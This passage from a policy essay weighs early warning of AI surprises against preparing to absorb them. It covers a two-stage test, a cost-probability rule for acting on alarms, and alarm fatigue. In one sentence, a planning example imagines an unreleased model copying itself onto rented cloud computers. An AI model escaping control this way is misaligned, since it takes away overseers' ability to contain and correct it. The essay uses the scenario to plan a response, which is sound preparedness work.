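
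The two tests together take 37 days. If they had started on the day of DeepSeek's preview, they would have ended on 27 December, 31 days before the market fell. K3 was a hosted model for only eleven days before its weights were due, so the slow test would have ended 26 days after that date. In a case like K3's, officials have to decide what to do about an alarm that is probably false before the slow test ends.

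*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as a choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more. A simple rule is to act when p × L > C, where p is the probability that the alarm is real, L is the loss that acting would prevent if the alarm is real, and C is the cost of acting. If p is 19 percent, L must be more than five times C. Asking banks to install overdue security updates could easily meet that standard, but forcing a company to withdraw a popular model usually wouldn't. If p is 81 percent, L need only be about 1.2 times C.

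Unconfirmed alarms should go to people who can respond with little effort, such as network defenders and the team that runs the slow test. A minister who received all nine alarms would soon start ignoring them. Schelling lists "the alarm that has gone off so often it has been disconnected" among the ways a government can be surprised.

### Surprises that are cheaper to absorb

Some sceptics think governments should spend less effort on predicting AI and more on preparing for whatever happens. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that officials can work out what they need to respond to many possible crises, but can't accurately assess and compare the risks. It gives the example of an unreleased model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers they would need to stop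 it, even if they don't know how likely it is.

In *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, Bar (2025) argues that intelligence agencies can't prevent every surprise, so they need to prepare methods for handling the aftermath. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend better forecasting, rehearsed response plans, and trusted people to explain a crisis to the public. They point out that blaming a failure of warning lets policymakers avoid responsibility for having made no plans. They also want a permanent devil's advocate to challenge policymakers' assumptions, though Betts had counted devil's advocates among the remedies that are impractical or create new problems.

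A simple calculation partly supports the sceptics. If the two-stage test catches 81 percent of surprises and leaders act in time on half of those warnings, warning helps in about 40 percent of cases. Even if it prevented all the harm in those cases, it would prevent less harm overall than preparation that halved the harm from every surprise. Preparation also works on surprises that nobody thought to test for.

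The mathematics results came as a surprise, but the manuscripts did no obvious harm. Earlier notice would have helped mathematicians choose their research topics, but that benefit was small enough that a government programme to predict the results would have been hard to justify. DeepSeek caused investors large paper losses, but Washington mostly needed an accurate explanation of the model. A team able to write one within a day of R1's release would have been nearly as useful as a forecast.

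Preparing for one danger can protect against another. A bank that had already switched to the newer American cryptographic standards for fear of quantum computers was protected from the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, even without a warning about AI.

Preparation can still be too much work without some warning to direct it, because no hospital can repair every flaw in its software at once. The lead time from Anthropic's announcement was useful to the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview because they could start with the flaws that the model found.

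Some harms are also too great to absorb. *The Closing Window* warns that without visibility into AI development, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. If an open-weight model could give expert help with designing a pathogen, nobody could recall the copies, and developing a vaccine would take far longer than downloading the model. For an ability like that, it would be reasonable to accept many false alarms for each real one, and to ask the developer to delay releasing the weights until the slow test was finished.
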